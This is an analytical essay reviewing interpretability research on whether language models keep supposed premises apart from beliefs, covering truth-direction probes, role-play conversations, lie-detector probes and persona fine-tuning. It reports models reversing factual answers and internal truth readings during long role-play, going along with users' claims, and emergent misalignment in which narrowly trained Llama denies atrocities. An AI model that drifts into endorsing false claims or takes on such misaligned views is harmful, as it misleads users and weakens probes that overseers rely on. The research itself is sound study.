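| Shared code | A probe trained on ordinary statements also separates what is true on the supposition from what is false on it. | That probe does no better than guessing, although one trained on suppositions succeeds. |
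| Quarantine | "In fact, her flight leaves at nine" scores much higher after the assertion but hardly changes after the supposition. | The sentence scores equally high after both. |
| Import of background beliefs | "On that assumption, she should be at the airport by seven" scores as true, and "Paris is in France" keeps its score. | The sentence about the airport doesn't score as true, or unrelated facts lose their scores. |
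| Different links to action | After the assertion, lowering the score for the departure time stops the assistant from booking a taxi. After the supposition, it changes only what the assistant says she would need to do. | The assistant books a taxi in both conversations, and lowering the score stops it in both. |
| Return to the earlier state | After "Let's drop that assumption", the score for "Her flight leaves at nine" goes back to what it was before the supposition. "We assumed that it left at nine" scores as true. | The score stays where the supposition had put it. |

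A shared code and the import of background beliefs are not, alone, evidence that a model separates supposition from belief. A mind that added every premise to its beliefs would have both, since it would reason from supposed and believed claims in the same way. But a model that lacked either one would differ from the mind that Nichols and Stich describe. It might keep suppositions in a different format from beliefs, or repeat a premise without being able to infer anything from it.

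The tests of quarantine, action and return can distinguish a believer from a mind that believes whatever it supposes, but only if researchers compare the supposition with an assertion. A direction that ignored everything before the test sentence would pass the quarantine test, because neither a supposition nor an assertion would move it. The model must also have reason to accept the assertion. Few people would believe a stranger who said that Paris is in Peru, so a model might be sensible to ignore that claim.

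Researchers have to look for a return to the earlier state within one conversation. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, each new conversation starts with the model in the same state, so a return between conversations would be automatic and would not be evidence of supposing. Researchers also need to compare supposition with assertion, because people take back assertions too. If the woman writes that she misread her ticket, the score should fall even if she had asserted the time. If she writes only that they should stop assuming nine o'clock, the score should fall if she had merely supposed the time, but she would have given the assistant no reason to doubt an earlier assertion.

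The test of action requires an intervention as well as a probe, and its results will be the hardest to interpret. An assistant may believe that a user's flight leaves at nine and still not book a taxi because it doesn't yet have her permission. It may also book one when she has only supposed the departure time, because it misunderstood her request. A better comparison would give the assistant clear permission to book whatever she actually needs, then change only whether she asserts the departure time or supposes it.

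## Does a supposed premise move the truth direction as an asserted one does?

A woman in bed thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the street outside is wet, and a 95 per cent chance if it has rained. Her probability for a wet street should rise to 95 per cent whether her husband tells her that it has rained or she only supposes so to decide which shoes she would need. A language model that marks "the street is wet" as true after a text about rain may therefore have accepted that it rained, or may only be working out what would follow if it had.

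### Where supposing and learning come apart

Supposing and learning give the same number only when the supposition is indicative, meaning that a person supposes something is in fact so and keeps everything else she knows. A counterfactual supposition is about how things would have been. If the woman has just seen that her street is dry and supposes that it did rain in the last five minutes, she will conclude that the rain missed her street. If she instead asks what would have happened had it rained, she will set aside what she saw and conclude that the street would be wet.

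Learning resembles indicative supposition. A trustworthy report of rain wouldn't persuade someone who knew the street was dry that it was wet. So if a text establishes that a street is dry and then introduces rain, a high score for "the street is wet" would suggest that the model is treating the rain counterfactually. An experiment would have to check whether the model might instead have lost track of the street being dry.

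Claims about the thinker's own beliefs are an exception even for indicative suppositions. Before her husband comes in, the woman can suppose that it has rained and that she doesn't know it, since it often rains without her knowing. Once he has told her, she can no longer think that she doesn't know. The formula still holds, because she has learned both that it rained and that someone told her so. A model that supposes rain should still treat "This assistant doesn't know whether it has rained" as true, while a model that has accepted a report of rain should treat it as false. But this test needs a truth direction that works on sentences about the model itself, and success on sentences about cities and sums doesn't show that a direction will work on these.

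For most claims, the best test is still to drop the premise. The woman's probability for a wet street should then return to 0.2 only if she had been supposing that it rained. Her belief that the street is probably wet *if* it rained should stay the same throughout.

This test is demanding for a language model because the premise stays in the text, and attention can carry information from it to every later token. The model doesn't change the activations it has already computed for the premise, so the score for "the street is wet" will fall only if the model uses the premise differently from then on.

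### Premises marked "correct" and "incorrect"

Schouten and colleagues measured how premises affect truth directions in four models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, OLMo-7B, and a version of OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions. One of their texts starts with a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight. It then labels the premise "December is during the winter for New York" as correct, and ends by labelling an answer as correct. The premise supports the answer "December" and contradicts "June". Other versions label the premise as incorrect. A second set of texts uses descriptions of pictures, such as the children playing in water from the first section. The probe uses the activation at the last full stop to give a probability that the answer, or the claim about the picture, is true.

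They built probes using difference of means, logistic regression, Collin Burns's method, and their own variant of Burns's method, which looks for a direction along which a sentence and its opposite are mirror images. Burns's method gave quite different directions from one layer to the next, so their main results use the other three. They trained each probe once on texts without premises and once on texts with premises marked correct.

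The woman's street can illustrate what a probe might be reading. If it reads an opinion that ignores the premise, it will stay at 0.2 whatever the text says about rain. If it reads what follows when the premise is taken as given, it will rise to 0.95 when the text calls "it rained" correct. When the text calls it incorrect, the reading will fall to about 0.12, assuming that the chance of rain was 10 per cent. The model might also judge for itself whether it rained, in which case the text's verdict should make no difference:

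0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.12 ≈ 0.2

A perfectly coherent thinker would end up with the same beliefs she started with, but a model might not, because the mention of rain could lead it to use information it had not used before.

Schouten and colleagues used four error scores to find out which of these patterns the probes followed. Write p(h) for the reading without a premise, p(h; q⁺) for the reading after a premise marked correct, and p(h; q⁻) for the reading after one marked incorrect. The premise effect is p(h; q⁺) − p(h), or 0.75 in the example. Each score is a multiple of this effect:

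- E1 is the size of the shift from p(h) when random letters replace the premise's words.
- E2 is the size of the shift when the premise is about something else.
- E3 = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / (p(h; q⁺) − p(h)), or zero if that is negative. It catches cases where calling a premise incorrect moves the reading the same way as calling it correct.
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |p(h; q⁺) − p(h)|. It measures how much the text's verdict on the premise matters.

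E1 and E2 should always be zero. A model that takes premises as given should have an E3 of zero and an E4 of at least 1 (in the rain example, 0.83 / 0.75, or about 1.1). A model that judges premises for itself should have an E4 of zero, and its E3 will be 1 if mentioning the premise moved the reading at all.

The table gives the results for the difference-of-means probe in the smaller Llama 2, at the layers where it was most accurate.

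| Score | Science questions, trained without premises | Science questions, trained with premises | Pictures, trained without premises | Pictures, trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (random letters) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| E2 (unrelated premise) | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| E3 (wrong-way shift) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| E4 (effect of the verdict) | 1.28 | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

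On the science questions, the probe trained with premises behaved almost exactly as if the model took them as given. It gave supported answers an average probability of 0.86 when the text called the premises correct and 0.52 when it called them incorrect. For contradicted answers, the averages were 0.16 and 0.49. Learning and indicative supposing would both produce this pattern, so we can't tell from it which one the model was doing.

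The probe trained without premises followed the same pattern, though less closely, so it didn't isolate an opinion of the model's own that was unaffected by the text. Schouten and colleagues found no layer of this model where a probe did better than guessing and also ignored the premises. The text had called the premises correct, so the model had no suppositions to keep separate from its beliefs. If the text had only supposed them, the result would be worrying, because a model that keeps suppositions separate should still track what it takes to be true without them.

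The results for picture descriptions were messier. The probe trained with premises gave supported claims an average score of 0.92 when the text called the description correct, and still gave them 0.77 when the text called it incorrect. The model probably wasn't judging the descriptions itself, since it had no pictures. The probe may have been responding partly to subject matter that the description and the claim shared. That would be somewhat reasonable, because a description of four children playing in water could be wrong only about the number of children.

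The high values of E1 and E2 are harder to defend. Random letters moved the readings about half as much as a real premise did, and sometimes nearly as much. The larger Llama 2 was no better, and on the science questions, random letters moved the probe trained without premises about one and a half times as much as a relevant premise. These scores somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the ratio grows when the model already knows the answer and a relevant premise has little effect. But a line of gibberish shouldn't change either a belief or a supposition about New York. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models were only partly coherent, and that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to them.

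They also found that in the later layers of OLMo, the instruction-tuned version was much more sensitive to whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. A model trained to go along with what users say might also represent their suppositions as true, but the experiment didn't test suppositions.

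### Changing the premise inside the model

Schouten and colleagues then changed the activations for the premises instead of the wording. Using science premises marked "correct" in the larger Llama 2, they pushed the activations for "correct" and the full stop after it towards falsity in layers 8 to 14. The probabilities of answers that the premises supported fell by at most about ten percentage points, and those of answers that the premises contradicted rose. The direction found by logistic regression had a smaller effect than the other two.

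This is good evidence that the model uses a premise's position along the direction to work out what follows, but the direction is only part of the mechanism. In the same model, changing the word "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the supported answers by about 25 points at the layers where the probes made the fewest errors.

The experiment also can't show whether the premise was a belief. In Nichols and Stich's theory, the same inference mechanism works on both the Belief Box and the Possible World Box, so changing a premise should change the conclusions in either box.

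The truth direction itself may change when a text has a premise. Schouten and colleagues got different directions from their two kinds of training, though the directions may be related. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (*How Context Shapes Truth*, 2026) compared the vectors that represent a statement's truth with and without context in four models. The vectors were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle layers. A probe trained only on bare sentences might therefore miss some of a premise's effect, so researchers who compare supposing with asserting should train probes on both.

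A probe can also classify a false claim in a prompt as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false claims in models, in some cases only by prompting. On standard truth probes, the implanted claims resembled known truths more than known falsehoods. This result is also consistent with either belief or supposition, because a model that merely supposed the claims in its prompt would produce it too.

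### How users word their beliefs

A user can state a belief outright, hedge it, or take it for granted in a question. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether such differences affect how much models go along with the user. They combined facts about the world with 17 kinds of expression, which varied in grammatical form, the source the user gave for the belief, how certain the user sounded, and tone. They put questions to 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and recorded whether each answer followed the user or the model's prior knowledge.

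Some wordings persuaded models more consistently than others. Larger models tended to follow the user less than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models less than models without that training. Instruction tuning seems to have had the opposite effect in OLMo, where it made the probe's readings more responsive to the text. The results are hard to compare, though, because the studies used different models and Du and colleagues measured answers, not internal states. A model might represent a user's claim as holding in the conversation and still answer from its own knowledge, or it might repeat the claim without accepting it.

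The benchmark covers ways of expressing a belief. Someone who supposes that Paris is in Peru isn't expressing a belief, so the results don't show how models would treat her.

Models can also misread a question about a user's belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports tests of whether ten models would confirm that a user held the belief she had just stated, even if it was false. Accuracy was 50 per cent higher for true claims than for false ones when the user began "I vaguely remember", but 14 per cent lower when she began "I seriously doubt". The models often checked whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. Telling them not to check the claim narrowed the gap and raised overall accuracy, so they could do the task but often mistook it for fact-checking. A model might misread "suppose" in a similar way, and a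 bad result would then reflect that misreading rather than an inability to separate supposition from belief.

### Supposing a premise and then dropping it

A brief search found no experiment that compares a truth direction after "suppose that p" with the same direction after "p", apart from the hypothetical contexts in studies of the router. It also found none that tests what remains after someone withdraws a supposition.

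The closest comparison concerns models' answers. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. One can easily suppose it, however. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether sentences of this kind make sense when a speaker called Robin says them. In one version, Robin sincerely states, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In another, a teacher has asked her to read a sentence from her worksheet and add a comment, so she is only reading the first half aloud.

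Reading aloud increased the share of "yes" answers by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence ending "but that's okay", the increases were 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Most of the models therefore distinguished vouching for a claim from saying the words.

The models may have been remembering the puzzle, however. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models which sentences a speaker could say in various situations and, separately, which situations she could be in if she said each sentence. The two sets of answers didn't match, and reasoning made the mismatches more frequent. Even a model that understood Robin perfectly would show only that it can attribute attitudes to her, not how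 it holds a premise it is asked to suppose.

Schouten and colleagues' texts could easily be adapted to test this. One version would say that the premise is correct, as the texts do now, and another would ask the model to suppose that it is. Both could then continue with "Let's stop assuming that." Their results show that random letters can move a probe half as far as a real premise, so the word "suppose" might also move it, whatever the model is asked to suppose. To control for this, researchers would have to include suppositions about unrelated subjects and subtract their effect.

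## Do stories and role-playing conversations change what is represented as true?

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how stories and role-playing conversations affect a truth direction. A chatbot produces many false sentences when it writes a story about people living inside the sun. It also does so when it describes the spiritual power of chakras, the centres of energy that some Indian religious traditions locate in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. The story is labelled as fiction, but a conversation can drift into role play without a label. The experiments come close to comparing a supposition with an assertion, though the researchers didn't use the word "suppose".

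### Scoring both answers to a question

The team prepared two groups of yes/no questions. General questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model itself ("Are you a large language model?"). The others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (the felt qualities of conscious experience). The factual answer was "Yes" as often as "No", so a probe would gain no advantage by favouring "Yes".

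The main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The researchers ran each question through it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at that last word. This gave them a reading for both answers, including the one Gemma wouldn't have given. They trained a logistic probe on 90 per cent of the general questions and kept the rest for testing.

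To summarise the readings, they computed a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other answer. The sum runs over all the questions in a set. The table shows the calculation for two made-up questions with made-up scores.

| Question | Factual answer | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
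|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras store physical energy? | No | 2 − (−1) = 3 | −3 − 0 = −3 |
| Are chakras a religious idea and not organs of the body? | Yes | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| Margin | | 5 | −4 |

A negative margin means that, overall, the false answers score higher than the true ones. In the last column, both answers to the second question score below zero, so the probe would classify both as false, but the margin still reflects which one scores higher. Something similar happened in one of the real conversations, where the scores of all the answers tended to fall.

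### Opposite day

In the first experiment, the user told Gemma that it was opposite day and asked it to give the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including one in which the model placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The announcement alone blurred the separation between true and false answers to general questions. After the examples, the separation reversed, and the false answers scored higher. A direction trained on questions about ethics also reversed, and both results held in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

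Gemma's answers followed the rules of opposite day, since it gave the factual answer to only 11.8 per cent of the general questions. The probe may therefore have learned to detect the answer the context called for, which is normally the true one. To correct for this, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, labelling the factual answer as factual in both. They used this more robust probe in their main experiments on conversations and stories.

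### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

They then replayed two longer conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One came from an earlier publication and was about whether the chatbot was conscious. The other was the conversation about chakras, where the facts are less open to dispute. In both cases, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. But the margin for questions about the conversation's topic fell below zero, so retraining the probe on opposite day had not prevented a reversal.

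Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of questions that it answered factually.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

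By the end of the chakra conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong and more than a third of the questions about its own nature, but it still did well on basic science questions.

The method favoured finding that general facts were stable, because the researchers chose which layer to read partly by how well the probe classified general questions within these same conversations. However, they found much the same pattern in every layer where they could read factuality reliably, starting about a third of the way through the model.

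The reversal was similar but somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may simply have been worse at following a long conversation. Du and colleagues found that a user's stated beliefs swayed larger models less, but their tests used single questions, not long exchanges.

The conversations could also change the effect of an intervention. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer, and pushing Gemma's activations along it made the model more likely to say "Yes". The same push made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation, but still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. So when researchers test whether a model uses a representation, the result may be wrong for any context other than the one they tested.

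Two further experiments changed the role partway through. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one copy claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth according to which side Gemma was taking. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. In it, the user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. This moved the readings on chakras well back towards the truth, but not far enough to make the margin positive. It also unexpectedly lowered the margin for general facts, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

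Finally, they tried two stories, each told in response to a user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the readings for related questions very little. A story about a language model that became conscious and had the same name as the model under test had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations had.

### Fiction with and without a label

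People can quarantine only what they recognise as pretence. The children at Leslie's tea party could recognise it from an adult's exaggerated movements. Someone who misses such signals and takes a joke seriously ends up with a false belief, even though her ability to pretend is intact. Similarly, a model that represents claims about chakras as true after a conversation full of them may have taken them as assertions, so it hasn't necessarily confused supposing with believing. The stories are a better test of quarantine because the request for a story indicates how to take what follows. A direction unaffected by anything before the question would also have stayed the same after a story, but the conversations show that earlier text does affect this one.

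With only two stories and a handful of conversations, the results could still depend on the particular texts. The fairest comparison is between the story about a conscious model and the conversation about consciousness, which share a subject but differ in more than their labels. In the conversation the model speaks for itself over many turns, while in the story it narrates what happens to a character, and the user's question then comes from outside the story. Labeling a conversation as a game also doesn't always prevent a reversal, since the original direction reversed in opposite day even though the user had announced the game. A cleaner experiment would replay the chakra conversation twice, with one version opening with an agreement to act out a scene.

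The researchers also asked only what was true after the story, not what was true in it. On Nichols and Stich's theory, someone who has imagined a civilisation inside the sun can reason about it while still believing that the sun is uninhabited. The small shift after the stories fits the claim that the belief persists, but it doesn't show whether Gemma would have marked "The people in the story live inside the sun" as true.

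### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think that Gemma's representations changed to fit the role it was playing. They contrast this with a more fundamental change in what the model knows or "believes". Their view draws on a wider theory of language models as role-players.

The scripted argument is their best evidence. A person doesn't start believing that she is conscious whenever it is her turn to speak and stop when her opponent replies. The partial recovery after the model criticised its own replies is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because a person who reread her claims and found them foolish would also change her mind.

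They also argue that role play would explain why the replayed conversations had much the same effect as one in which Gemma wrote its own replies. This seems to be weak evidence for role play, because a model processes a text the same way whether it wrote or received it. Its activations at the end of a conversation depend only on the words, so if taking part in the conversation changed its beliefs, replaying the same words would change them too.

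The general facts held steady, but that doesn't help distinguish pretence from belief either, because people keep most of their background beliefs both when they pretend and when they convert. Someone who comes to believe in chakras still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum.

A pretender, unlike a convert, still holds a belief that contradicts the pretence. A child who pretends an empty cup is full still has "the cup is empty" in her Belief Box. To show that Gemma was only playing a role, researchers would have to find a trace of its usual answer about chakras while it was giving the opposite one. This design couldn't reveal such a trace, because the direction it followed reversed along with Gemma's answers. That direction may track the views of whichever character is speaking, while the model represents its usual view elsewhere. Or the model may have had no other view left by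 the end of the conversation.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model still represents its usual answer as true when a prompt openly assigns it a role. The researchers had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer questions as 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They also collected each model's ordinary, correct answers, then put both the ordinary and in-character answers after the same instruction to play the character, so that a probe couldn't use the instruction to tell them apart.

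Many earlier probes failed this test, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer was likely or followed instructions. A probe from Cooney's study had an AUROC of 0.328 in Llama 3.3 70B, well below chance. A new probe, whose training included questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, scored 0.976 in that model and averaged at least 0.900 in each of the three models. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) likewise found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a study of historical characters, that prompting alone had little effect on what a model represented as true.

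These results make the role-play interpretation more plausible, but they don't settle what happened to Gemma. Von Klinski and colleagues mostly used one-sentence instructions, and each conversation contained one question. Their new probe was trained on much the same kind of contrary examples as the probe retrained on opposite day, and that probe still reversed after a long conversation. If the new probe still separated true from false claims about chakras at the end of that conversation, this would be good evidence that Gemma had kept its usual answer.

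If a truth direction develops because it helps a model predict text, it might well come to reflect what the current speaker is likely to say. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that one possible cause of truth directions is that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. They trained a very small model on text with this property. It first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line, which helped it predict what came next. This simple account doesn't explain why a conversation full of false claims about chakras did not change how general facts were represented.

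### When the subject doesn't exist

The new probe did worst on fictional characters. In Llama, its score fell to 0.892 for the wizard and 0.894 for a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. One question for the wizard was whether a winged horse is a living animal, and it's unclear whether this is about zoology or the books.

A probe with only two classes, "true" and "false", has to put every sentence in one of them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third class, "neither". Its dataset has about 22,700 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Of these, 6,252 belong to the new class, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The researchers generated the names with a program and chose ones that appear neither in the real world nor in fiction, so that no model could have learned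 anything about them.

Their method trains three classifiers, one each for true, false and "neither" statements, and combines the results into three probabilities. It uses the activations for every token in the sentence, because the last one may not contain all the relevant information. In 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, this worked better than ordinary two-way probes, even when the researchers let those probes abstain. The two-way probes often classed statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence.

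The directions for "true" and "false" were also nearly at right angles, rather than exact opposites. They scored 1.93 on a measure where 1 means they lie along a single line and 2 means they are at right angles. Pushing activations along the "true" direction raised the probability of the correct word relative to a random one, so the model seems to use that direction.

A third class, "neither", brings a probe closer to a belief box because it represents having no view about Staakess better than a middling probability does. But the class doesn't cover fiction, only statements the model knows nothing about. A classifier might also recognise these statements just because their words are strange, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say researchers should check whether such statements are a good stand-in for what models don't know.

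A model may know a lot about fictional places, unlike invented ones. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared statements about fictional and invented things in 21 models, some with over 70 billion parameters. They added 3,952 statements about fictional cities, medicines and words, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which comes from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. They estimated how familiar each kind of statement was from the probabilities that the models gave to its key words. On average, the familiarity of fictional statements fell between that of ordinary false statements and that of statements about invented things.

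One experiment put 100 fictional or invented statements before a true one and asked the model whether the last statement was true, false or neither. The table shows how many truths a model accepted without the preceding statements but failed to accept with them, as a median across models. There are two figures for invented statements because the experiment used two sets of invented names, one imitating the spelling patterns of the factual statements and the other those of the fictional statements.

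| Statements placed first | Truths about cities no longer accepted | Truths about words no longer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 51% and 53% | 49% and 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and correct according to the story | 17% | 29% |

So familiar fiction disturbed the models' answers less than invented claims did. This fits the contrast between stories and conversations, since Bikini Bottom is recognisably fictional but nothing marks "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" as made up. However, the figures probably overstate how many beliefs the models lost. After reading 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model might answer "neither" about an Indian city because it is treating the whole exercise as imaginary geography.

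The effects on probes were much smaller. Dies and colleagues trained one probe to separate real truths from everything else, then trained a second with the fictional statements relabelled as true. The second probe rejected less than 2 per cent of the real truths about cities that the first had accepted, and less than 8 per cent of those about words. The figures were also low when invented statements were relabelled instead, though often somewhat higher than for fiction.

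In this second experiment, the models read the same sentences throughout, and only the labels given to the probe changed. The result shows that a probe can group fiction with truth without losing many truths. It doesn't show that the models kept their beliefs internally while changing their answers, or how a model's representation of an Indian city changes after the model reads about Bikini Bottom. To measure that change, researchers would have to train a probe on real truths and falsehoods, then apply it to the same sentence with and without the fictional statements in front of it.

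## Does a model playing a historical figure represent that figure's errors as true?

Charles Darwin would probably have said that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Physicists have since abandoned the aether, but a language model playing Darwin will give the same answer he would have. Sturgeon and colleagues used historical figures to test whether a role changes only a model's output or also what the model represents as true. Historical figures suit this kind of test better than invented ones because we know roughly what they believed, and models have learned the modern answers.

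### Errors Darwin would and wouldn't have made

Ten of the study's 15 roles were real people, including Herodotus and Richard Nixon, and the other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each role, Anthropic's Claude wrote 120 false statements that the figure would probably have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted that the aether exists but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so if playing Darwin raises the scores of the errors he would have accepted more than those he would have rejected, the role is probably the cause. Claude also wrote true statements, including some that the figure would have accepted and some that the figure would have denied, such as continental drift in Darwin's case.

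The researchers put two models, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, into these roles in four ways:

- A prompt described the figure's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life, in the first person, let the model work out who was speaking without giving the name.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers that Claude had written in character.
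- Character training started from a short description of the figure's voice and worldview. Another model answered questions to fit the description, and the researchers trained the model under test to prefer those answers to its own. They then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

When asked for its name, birthplace and occupation, Llama answered in character every time with the prompt and 98.4 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. With 32 examples, it did so only 50.4 per cent of the time, largely because it never identified some of the more obscure figures.

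### A scale from false to true

The probe was a logistic one, trained on Marks and Tegmark's plain factual statements. It read the activation at the last token of each test statement, which appeared in the user's turn of a conversation. Training can shift or stretch a model's raw scores, so the researchers converted them to a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − f) / (t − f)

Here s is the statement's raw score, and f and t are the average raw scores of false and true statements. The calibrated score is therefore 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one. If false statements average −2 and true ones average 2, a raw score of −1 becomes a calibrated score of 0.25. The "lift" is a statement's calibrated score after the intervention minus its calibrated score before.

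For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. After such training, 6 per cent of Llama's answers to unrelated open questions were misaligned, up from none.

They also tested behaviour. They wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

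| Training | Change on the 0–1 scale | What the change measures | Claims defended | Claims reasoned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | Lift of the figure's errors | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | Lift of the figure's errors minus lift of the matched errors | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Lift of claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible | 56% | 82% |

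So fine-tuning produced a convincing Darwin, but the model still represented his errors much as it had before. After fine-tuning, the figures' errors averaged 0.43 on the probe's scale, while truths the figures would have accepted averaged 0.86. But subtracting the increase from fine-tuning puts the errors at about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average false statement. The probe may be responding partly to how plausible the errors sound, and disbelief doesn't necessarily end at the midpoint of the scale.

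The low rate of defence supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker evidence than it seems. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of the study, the fine-tuned Darwin withdraws his claim about the aether, saying he is no physicist. A real believer might do the same if told that many experts disagreed, and the prompt had described Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't fully explain the low rate, because when the claims were truths that their figures would have accepted, the fine-tuned models defended them 64.9 per cent of the time.

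Probe scores also partly predicted which individual errors fine-tuned models would defend when challenged. The models defended about 7 per cent of the errors that scored one standard deviation below the average, and about 27 per cent of those that scored one standard deviation above it.

### The protection gap

A role could still change the scores of a figure's errors without making the model represent them as true. The researchers measured this effect with the "protection gap", the change in the score of the figure's own errors minus the change in the score of the matched errors.

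When the prompt put Llama into a role, the probe's scores at layer 30 fell by an average of 1.88 raw units for the matched errors but only 0.91 for the figure's own errors, a gap of 0.97. No scores rose, so "protection" here means that the figure's own errors fell less. Even scores for simple facts that are true in every era fell by 2.38, so much of the drop must come from the format of the conversation or some other general effect of the prompt.

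At layer 56 the gap was +0.86 for the prompt, +0.46 for 32 examples, +0.93 for persona fine-tuning and +0.56 for character training. It was positive for all 15 roles with every method, except for one role after character training. These figures also appear to be in raw units, so they aren't comparable with the lifts in the table.

The most likely explanation is that playing a role makes the model represent claims from the period as slightly less false. The particular figure seems to matter less. When one control replaced a figure's biography with facts about the other 14 figures, Llama still showed a gap of +0.67, compared with +0.88 for the right biography. Unrelated encyclopedia facts produced a gap of about a third of a point. In Qwen, however, only the right biography produced a positive gap.

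Alternatively, the probe may detect which statements fit the text. In a conversation set in 1882, a sentence about the aether is unsurprising. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence, but they offer some evidence that the model represents truth separately from endorsement by the figure. They trained a second probe to separate the figure's own errors from the matched ones. It was 95.2 per cent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

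A probe could find this second direction just by learning how discarded theories differ from made-up errors, and they differ whether or not the model is playing Darwin. So the direction may not represent what is true in the pretence, as the contents of Nichols and Stich's Possible World Box do.

### When training turns the direction itself

Unlike prompting, training changes a model's parameters, and it can also change the truth direction. A probe fitted before the training may then miss a real change, and one fitted afterward may pick up something the training added. The researchers therefore compared the two probes.

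Persona fine-tuning barely turned the truth direction at layer 30, where the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.97. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. Character training thus turned the direction further than emergent misalignment did, while apparently changing less of what the model represented as true. Rotation is therefore a poor measure of such changes, although the researchers suggest that the rotation under emergent misalignment is a sign of a changed worldview.

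The emergent misalignment result holds with both probes. In Llama, denials of atrocities scored 0.29 higher with the new probe and 0.48 higher with the old probe on its original scale.

Character training is harder to assess. The +0.124 in the table comes from layer 30, where a probe trained on bare sentences classified Llama's chat-formatted sentences no better than chance. At layer 56, where the probe worked well, the same comparison gave +0.04 with the old probe, +0.201 with a new one, and +0.39 with the old direction but recalculated ends of the scale. All three figures are positive, and 61 per cent of the gap remained after the researchers removed the direction that separates the figure's errors from the matched errors. Character training therefore probably changed what Llama represented as true, but the size of the change is unclear.

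It also made Llama 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths. Scores for truths that the figures would have denied fell correspondingly on the new probe, but not on the old one.

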